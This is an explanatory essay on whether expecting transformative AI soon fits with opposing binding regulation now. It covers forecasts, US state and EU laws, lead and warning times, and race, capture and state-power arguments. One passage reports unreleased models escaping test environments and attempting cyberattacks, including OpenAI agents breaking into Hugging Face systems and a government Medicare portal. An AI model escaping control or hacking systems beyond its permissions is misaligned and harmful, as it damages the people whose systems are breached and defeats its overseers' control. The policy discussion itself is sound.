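# Expecting Transformative AI Soon While Opposing Binding Regulation Now: Is the Combination Consistent?

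## What short timelines and binding regulation mean

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it within a few years, including some who are building it, have argued that lawmakers should wait before placing binding rules on its developers. These two views seem to conflict, because lawmakers have little time to wait if the technology is nearly here.

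Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has held both views. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecasts that if the trends behind recent progress continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that some years earlier, he and others already strongly suspected that AI would soon reshape policy as the industrial revolution had. Yet he explains that Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that it was too early for detailed safety legislation. The company believed that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons that threatened millions. But it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and it feared that an early law would create pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers. It therefore favored disclosure, with developers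 publishing their safety procedures and test results and reporting serious incidents.

Amodei wrote this account after changing his recommendation, and he now wants mandatory testing and government power to block a model. The account is therefore better evidence of how someone can hold both views than of what Anthropic did at the time.

### When people expect transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions in 2016, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often replace it with something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND. Both versions define transformative AI by its effects. Most published forecasts are instead about artificial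 general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define by ability, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or national security. These moments can be years apart. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so the old lags are a poor guide. The earliest moment matters most for safety rules, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it widely.

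A person has short timelines if they put substantial probability on transformative AI arriving within about five years, which from December 2026 means by about the end of 2031. Even someone who puts the chance at only one in four would qualify on most readings.

The forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected, which run to early 2026, are far apart:

- In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about full automation of labor instead, the median was 2116.
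- On Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, the median date for AGI was about 2033, against about 2070 in 2020. The site uses a lower bar for AGI than many other definitions do.
- Models that extrapolate from computing power give central estimates around 2030 when analysts feed them recent data.
- Some leaders of frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, expected AGI within one to four years.

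Amodei's June 2026 forecast falls in the last group. It points to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028, on the condition that scaling holds.

Definitions explain only part of this spread, since people in the same organization who look at the same data still disagree. None of the methods has a track record on this question. One analysis of past predictions, based on a small dataset, found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the prediction. Laboratory leaders see systems that outsiders do not, but they have a commercial interest in being believed. The clearest signal is probably that surveys, forecasting sites and computing models have all shifted toward earlier dates, though the survey figure was three years old by the end of 2026.

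On these numbers, short timelines are not a fringe position. The forecasts from laboratory leaders and computing models fall within five years. The Metaculus median falls just outside that range, but a forecaster whose median is 2033 probably still sees a substantial chance of arrival by 2031. Only the survey respondents, as a group, seem to have long timelines. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for early arrival much as defense planners prepare for a Taiwan crisis, without first agreeing on its probability. They call the one-to-four-year forecasts "an argument for urgency", meaning urgency in preparing, which may or may not include new law.

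### A ladder of regulation

Binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers that carry penalties, or that come with a power to stop a model. It includes light duties, such as publishing a document. Substantive rules are the binding rules that go further than disclosure and require safety measures, testing or permission. The instruments under discussion in 2026 form a rough ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest:

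- Voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks that tie stricter precautions to particular dangerous capabilities before any American law required one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
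- Disclosure duties. Developers must publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents, but they choose the precautions themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a federal bill of this kind from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- Audits. An outside party checks whether a developer did what the law and its own published framework require.
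- Mandatory testing. Someone must test the model itself for dangerous capabilities. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
- Power to block. The government can stop a release or order a model offline. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft that combines this power with a duty of care for AI companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want powerful models to have a "kill switch" and want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns.
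- A ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

In mid-September 2026 none of the bills before Congress seemed to have the support it needed to pass, Roll Call found.

The meaning of "delay regulation" depends on where a person stands on this ladder. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-regulate" and do not need the government to tell them to slow down. He opposes nearly everything above voluntary commitments, and he may not be calling for delay at all, since he named no condition under which binding rules would become appropriate. John Bailey, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think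 tank, argues that mandatory transparency should come first because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He accepts binding regulation now and would postpone only rules that prescribe particular safety measures.

Amodei has argued for waiting on two different levels of regulation. In 2023 and 2024 he applied the argument to testing requirements. In June 2026 he supports those requirements, with third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and with government power to block a model that fails. But he also expects that AI may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, which might call for harsher measures, and about those he writes, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." A person can therefore support strong regulation and still want to delay stricter measures, so anyone who calls that position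 inconsistent has to specify which measure the person wants to postpone.

Supporting a federal AI bill can also mean supporting preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would add federal disclosure duties and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A supporter of either bill could be adding one binding rule while postponing another. The administration has also worked against state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judged to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq reports.

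### What binds developers in December 2026

Three American state laws and one European Union law matter most for frontier developers. Only the California and EU laws have their main duties in force already.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million |
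| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for safety framework and audit | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 for new duties; August 2, 2026 for enforcement | Reporting required | Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

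The state laws cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

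SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The duty to comply goes beyond pure disclosure because it makes the company's own promises legally binding. But the company still writes those promises, so a developer that followed a weak framework would satisfy that duty.

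New York's law follows the same pattern with shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a license, but the statement mostly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

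In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements and on the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model.

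The EU's rules go further. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate risks. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require risk mitigation and impose the fines in the table, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related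 to AI Act obligations*.

It is less clear how strictly the EU rules will be enforced. The Commission's AI Office plans to use "technical compliance dialogues" with companies before turning to its formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the organization Pour Demain that the office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the job. The same article notes that the Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems does not directly affect its powers over general-purpose models. Still, for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU maximum is at least 3%.

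The largest developers now face mandatory disclosure, and in Europe they also face mandatory testing. The current American dispute is mostly about substantive rules.

### Four positions and one puzzle

People who doubt that transformative AI will arrive soon also disagree about whether to regulate it now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and a year later he urged the US Senate to require safety review before companies deploy AI widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the transformation will take decades. They supported transparency but opposed restricting who may build powerful models, preferring to make society more resilient. The table sorts these positions by support for substantive rules at the date given.

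| | Substantive rules now | Substantive rules later |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Amodei, June 2026: require testing and let the government block models | Anthropic, 2023–24, in Amodei's account: disclosure first, because nobody yet knows what to require |
| Long timelines | Marcus, 2022–23: no AGI by 2029, but safety review before wide deployment | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: decades of gradual change, so avoid drastic restrictions |

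Three of the cells are easy to explain. People who expect an upheaval soon have an obvious reason to want rules soon. Marcus can point to harms from existing systems, which do not depend on any forecast about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to wait because, if change takes decades as they forecast, lawmakers can watch it unfold and still act in time.

That last thought depends on how two intervals compare. Lead time is the time from the decision to legislate until a rule is in force and enforceable. Warning time is the time from the evidence of danger that persuades lawmakers until the harm itself. It is easy to believe that warning time will exceed lead time if timelines are long, but much harder if they are short. The Illinois governor signed the state's bill in July 2026, but its audit requirement does not start until January 2028, which is inside the window in which Amodei expects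 powerful AI.

The puzzle therefore concerns the upper right cell, which Anthropic has left. By Amodei's account, his forecast was short before and after the move, but new evidence had appeared, above all the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. So a short timeline does not by itself settle whether to support binding regulation now, and those who would wait need some further reason.

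The reasons given for and against delay have established names. Option value is the benefit of postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known, and Amodei appeals to it when he describes Anthropic's earlier policies as ones that "preserve optionality". Lock-in is the persistence of a rule, a technology or a distribution of power after the reasons for it have gone, and it could happen with a bad early law or a bad early technology. Critics of delay reply that regulatory learning, meaning what regulators find out by operating rules, trials or reporting duties, cannot start until one of these is in place. They can also invoke the precautionary principle, a family of principles which hold that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify postponing protection against it. Both sides can cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control early on, when its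 effects are unknown, but hard to control by the time people know them.

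## The charge of inconsistency, premise by premise

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) described a version of this puzzle that he kept encountering. Writers he admired argued that near-future AI could kill thousands or even millions of people and agreed that the law should target such disasters, but they opposed bills that did so. He named Kevin Frazier, who had just argued against New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticized California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ball and Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to preempt all state AI laws. Salib is skeptical of most AI regulation himself and counted the three among the most honest writers on the subject, but he thought they were making a systematic error.

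The RAISE bill that Salib defended was tougher than the law New York enacted. It required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Frazier objected that these penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general had few resources and would use them badly, that key terms were ambiguous, and that there might not be enough independent auditors.

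Salib argued that these objections would count against almost any law, since all laws contain vague terms, all regulators are short of resources, and any given compliance cost hurts a startup more than a large company. He did not call the objections wrong, but he added that a vague standard has an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. This point matters for Anthropic's reasoning in 2023 and 2024. Not knowing what to require is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but lawmakers can impose a duty to take reasonable care without knowing the details.

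Salib also thought the three writers had three blind spots:

- They overlooked how well these bills did on their own criteria. Both bills exempted companies that spent less than $100 million on training runs, barred private lawsuits, capped penalties and let each company choose its precautions. Salib expected the three to agree that the average AI bill is horrible, which gave them little reason to hope for a better one from Congress.
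- They wanted preemption too early. No state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not create a patchwork. Other states might simply copy it, and Congress could still override state laws later if they began to conflict.
- They were waiting for a federal law that was not coming. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and the ban on state laws then before Congress would have lasted ten years. "Four years is an eternity in the world of AI," Salib wrote.

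Ball later worked in the White House as an AI adviser. After leaving, he discussed SB 53 in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. He doubted that mandatory disclosures would make the average American trust AI companies more, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." So at least one of the three had objections that did not apply to every law. However, SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047. It left out liability for catastrophic harm, and legislators had just removed its audit requirement. Ball's remark therefore shows that he could accept a light rule, but not whether he would have accepted any strict one.

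Salib was roughly right about copying, although New York copied California rather than the reverse. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the plan was already to rewrite it largely in California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The maximum fines fell to a tenth of those in the bill. Salib was also right that Congress would not act soon.

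### The argument in five steps

Salib was writing about particular bills. The general charge, against anyone who expects transformative AI soon and wants binding rules to wait, needs more steps:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within about five years.
2. It may cause a catastrophe.
3. Binding rules made now would reduce that risk on balance, after counting any harm the rules do.
4. Rules made only after a clear warning would come too late.
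5. So lawmakers should make binding rules now.

The conclusion follows if one also assumes that lawmakers should adopt a worthwhile protection now if they cannot get it later. But the forecast is only step 1, so someone could be certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 and still reject the conclusion. They might expect the AI to be benign, think the available rules would do more harm than good, or expect enough warning to legislate in time.

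As Amodei describes its earlier position, Anthropic accepted steps 1 and 2 but rejected step 3 for detailed safety rules. It also seems to have assumed that step 4 was false, because starting with disclosure makes most sense if lawmakers will have time to act on what companies disclose.

A short timeline still affects the other steps. It makes step 4 more plausible, but it can also weaken step 3, because a rule that takes years to come into force may arrive after the danger.

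### Contradiction, mismatch and insincerity

People who call the combination inconsistent may be making any of three accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

A person's statements are logically contradictory if they cannot all be true. "Transformative AI will probably arrive by 2030" and "Congress should wait" can both be true, so holding both views is not enough to show a contradiction. A critic would have to show from the person's own statements that they also accept steps 2, 3 and 4, and few people have committed themselves on all three.

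Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, perhaps as early as the end of 2026. He had previously advocated "no regret" measures, which are useful whenever AI arrives. They included building up third-party evaluation, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chips and electricity, and securing AI companies against theft. He asked whether these would be enough if the short forecasts were right, and answered, "almost certainly not!" Yet he hesitated to call for mandatory third-party testing before release. He thought that if the forecast was wrong, such a mandate would be very costly and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047.

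Clark did not contradict himself, because he had not accepted that mandatory testing would help on balance. His essay better fits the second accusation, a mismatch of means and ends, in which the policies a person supports would not achieve their own goal if their own forecast came true. The evidence for a mismatch is a list of the measures someone supports and the dates when each could take effect. Salib's charge is also one of mismatch, since he accepted that his opponents wanted to prevent disasters and doubted only that their advice would do so.

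Clark has a partial defense. He was unsure of the forecast, and a policy that suits one possible future may be a poor choice across all of them. But his essay describes the regrets from acting too early in much more detail than those from acting too late, and a fair comparison needs both. He also presented the question as open and asked for a wider discussion, so he was closer to undecided than opposed. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 (Anthropic, 2025). Although it would have preferred federal rules, it wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Anthropic was applying the timing argument to a disclosure law, so the endorsement did not address Clark's worry about mandatory testing.

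The third accusation is insincerity. The speaker may not believe the forecast, or may believe it but have an undisclosed reason for opposing rules, and people often confuse these two charges. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), linking to a Politico interview in which Clark gave a similar forecast, wrote that he tends to ignore such claims from AI labs, which are raising money and trying to influence policy. He made a partial exception for Clark because of the quality of Clark's newsletter. The policy researcher Miles Brundage made the second accusation against OpenAI. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reported that Brundage called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as keen on federal leadership when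 it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that the company just wanted fewer bills.

Bold forecasts help a company raise money and light regulation saves it money, so an insincere company might well say both things. A sincere one might too, so the combination alone is weak evidence about a company's sincerity. Better evidence would be conduct that goes against the company's interests, such as supporting a specific rule that would bind it, or lobbying in private for the position it takes in public. Brundage's point has some force because OpenAI could have easily answered it by naming the federal rule it wanted. But even proof of insincerity would have no bearing on the five steps, because a company can argue for delay in bad faith and still be right.

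### Warning time against lead time

The forecast matters most at step 4. Waiting is safe only if warning time is longer than lead time and the rule also works.

Warning time is hard to estimate, but past legislation gives some idea of lead time. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) for California, and, for New York, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) and the law firm Davis Polk.

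| Law | Starting point | Political decision | In force and enforceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 21, 2021 | Agreement between Council and Parliament, December 9, 2023 | Power to fine providers, August 2, 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 7, 2025 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Just under 12 months |
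| New York RAISE Act | Passed by mid-June 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025; final version signed March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | About 18 months from passage |

The EU spent almost exactly half of its five years negotiating a political agreement, and the rest formally adopting the rules and phasing them in, including a first year in which duties applied without fines.

California's one-year figure makes lawmaking look faster than it is, because SB 53 followed long preparation. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, recounts that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Counting from the veto gives about 15 months, and counting from the start of SB 1047 would give more. SB 53 also met little resistance in the legislature, where the Senate first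 passed it 37 to 0 and the Assembly later passed it 59 to 7.

The two timelines are also not directly comparable, because the EU's duties go well beyond those in SB 53. More demanding rules probably take longer to put into effect, because someone has to write standards, hire staff and find qualified testers. The audit clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would not have taken effect until 2030. There are only a few cases to go on, and political opposition explains some of the difference. But if the pattern holds, California's one-year lead time is a poor guide to how long it would take to introduce the substantive rules that lawmakers would most want after a serious warning.

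If a legislature started in December 2026, it would have an enforceable rule by December 2027 at California's pace, in the middle of Amodei's forecast window, or in March 2032 at the EU's pace, just outside the range of short timelines. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast and wants to wait for more evidence before imposing EU-style duties would have to explain why the next such law would be passed and enforced several times faster than the last one.

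There is some reason to think it could. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, about seven months later. Amending a law seems much quicker than making one, at least when lawmakers agree. That helps places that already have a basic law. But these amendments mostly gave companies more time, so lead time can grow even after a law has passed. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products now apply from August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal.

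### Arriving soon and arriving suddenly

How soon transformative AI arrives and how abruptly it arrives are separate questions. AI could reach that level in 2028 through a series of visible steps, with smaller accidents along the way, or in 2045 in a single jump that nobody foresaw. Lawmakers who waited for warnings might do well in the first case and badly in the second, even though the first has the shorter timeline.

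Still, the date of harm limits how long lawmakers have to respond to a warning. If harm comes in mid-2028, a warning that appears after December 2026 gives them at most about 18 months. How gradually AI progresses determines how much of that time they can use, but it cannot give them more. Eighteen months would be enough to make a law at California's pace, but far too little at the EU's. So expecting transformative AI soon is consistent with waiting to regulate if progress is gradual, lawmakers take warnings seriously, and the law they need can be made quickly.

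Some early warnings have arrived. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* connects these calls to incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one incident, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI developers. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also broken into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. These incidents count against the view that dangerous AI will give no sign before a catastrophe. But warning time begins only when the evidence persuades lawmakers, and in September 2026 Speaker Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

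The philosopher Toby Ord defends step 4 on other grounds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks nobody should have a narrow forecast. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that this uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, when it will be too late for anything except "knee-jerk responses", so governments that wait for certainty are in effect choosing the crudest measures.

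This is a good argument against waiting to regulate until we know when AI will transform society. It is weaker against waiting for evidence of danger, because lawmakers can learn that models escape from test environments without knowing that date. A defender of delay can therefore accept everything Ord says about forecasts and still expect useful warnings.

### "What" before "when", and the reply from futility

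The five steps do not distinguish between kinds of "binding rules." A natural reply is that nobody can judge when to regulate without knowing what the rule would require. Lawmakers need little foresight to require that developers have some safety framework and be honest about it. But a law that mandated the tests known in 2023 might have committed developers to the wrong ones for years. Ball's concern about locking in a bad arrangement, as the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarizes it, also depends on which rule is proposed.

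This reply answers the general form of the charge, because step 3 may be true of disclosure and false of licensing. But Salib thought that anyone who rejects a bill in favor of a better one should be able to describe the better one and have some reason to believe that lawmakers will offer it. A person with short timelines also needs to say what would make a stricter rule appropriate, and roughly when they expect that to happen. If they expect dangerous systems within two years, "later" has to mean within two years. Someone who rejects every rule for its content, and never says what content would be acceptable, fits the pattern that puzzled Salib.

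A more pessimistic reply is that rules could not take effect in time. On the shortest forecasts, this may be true of a law on the EU's schedule. Step 3 would then fail for that law, because a rule cannot reduce the risk of a catastrophe that happens before it takes effect.

Few forecasts are that narrow, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, sees about a 28 percent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current presidential term, by Ord's reading of his published distribution. By that estimate, a rule in force by December 2027 would have at least a 72 percent chance of preceding such AI. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so on his numbers even a law on the EU's schedule would probably be in time.

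Futility is also a poor reason to oppose a rule. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* grants that weak laws are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own and that little time may remain before superintelligence. It concludes that advocates should probably spend most of their effort on stronger measures. But it points out that publicly supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not crowd out a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. If a rule is nearly useless but imposes little burden, it makes sense to be nearly indifferent to it. Someone who opposes the rule has to argue that it does harm, which is a separate claim from saying it will come too late.

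The futility reply, that a rule lawmakers start on today would come too late, doesn't justify waiting either, because a rule they start on next year would come even later. Someone who believes this should look for something faster than legislation, such as voluntary agreements or powers that governments already have, or conclude that law cannot help.

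## Reasons to oppose rules that do not depend on timing

Someone with short timelines can consistently reject step 3 of the charge, the claim that binding rules made now would reduce risk on balance. People who reject it usually give one of four reasons: rivals abroad would gain, large companies would use the rules to shut out competitors, governments would abuse their new powers, or more people would die if progress slowed. None of these reasons is about when transformative AI will arrive, but a short timeline makes some of them stronger and others weaker.

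### Rivals abroad

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks a federal AI regulator would make AI models wait for approval. In a post reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, he wrote that it would also "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Supporters of regulation share part of this worry. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." If a small lead could decide a conflict, and the rival would build AI less carefully or use it more harmfully, a rule that delayed American developers by a few months could increase the total danger.

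The best reply is that most proposed rules cost far less than that. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. He estimates that testing for dangerous capabilities costs about $25 million, on a training run that costs at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. Further rules requiring outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent. The ten-to-one advantage would then fall to about 9.8 to one.

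Chip exports matter far more by Alexander's figures. He cites projections that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only about twice as much if the government allowed sales of advanced chips to China. He notes that Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race with China while also working to loosen export controls. Loosening those controls seems at odds with winning the race, although this does not refute the race argument against safety rules.

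Alexander's figures date from 2025, and he was thinking of laws like SB 53. Amodei's November 2026 proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. A single wait would use up between 8 and 25 percent of a one-to-two-year lead, and each new generation of models would require another wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Still, the race argument seems much stronger against repeated waits that China does not match than against disclosure or testing.

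It also matters how dangerous the technology is. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, describes a simple game in which two players decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten. If that chance is 50 percent, the first player can expect these payoffs:

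| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the payoffs stay the same but the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, building is better whatever the other player does, and above 90 percent, holding back is always better. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds can't be applied to real AI. But the example shows that a rival's existence is not enough to justify racing.

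In the middle range, both players would prefer mutual restraint, and each builds only because it fears the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that competition over superintelligence is this kind of trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, such as the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply a higher risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

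A short timeline strengthens the race argument if a few months' lead is decisive, but it also strengthens the case for safeguards, because the winner would deploy a decisive technology with protections built in a hurry. A short timeline also makes America's lead in chips more secure. Alexander writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, which is too late if transformative AI arrives by 2031.

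### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 plan an obvious case. He argued that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

He is right about fixed costs. A $25 million testing program is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it would put most startups out of business. Kahn reported that Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

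The dispute is then about which developers a law should cover. In an October 2026 post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and would eventually apply to much of Silicon Valley. Congress could meet that objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, and a law limited to the largest developers would miss many of them.

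Other critics share this suspicion but want stricter government control. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He predicts that outside evaluators who work inside an AI company will either end up taking jobs there or be outmatched by its staff, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He proposes government enforcement backed by large fines. So the capture argument can show that a company should not write its own rules, but a further argument is needed to show that having no rules would be better. Kahn points out that big restaurant chains probably comply with food safety law more easily than smaller restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

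A short timeline mostly weakens the capture argument, because the harm from capture builds up over years as challengers fail to appear. A startup that cannot afford to train a frontier model in December 2026 is unlikely to be leading the field in 2028, with or without new rules. But if whoever leads when transformative AI arrives keeps that position permanently, even a brief handicap for challengers could matter a great deal.

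### Power in the hands of the state

Sacks also argues that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". On this view, officials who can decide which models may run could favor their allies, punish companies that criticize them, or keep the best systems for surveillance. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue similarly in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The bill they oppose would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to monitor and control the technology, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They suspect the real aim of such bills is government control.

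This argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A power to block models gives officials far more to abuse than a duty to publish a safety framework does.

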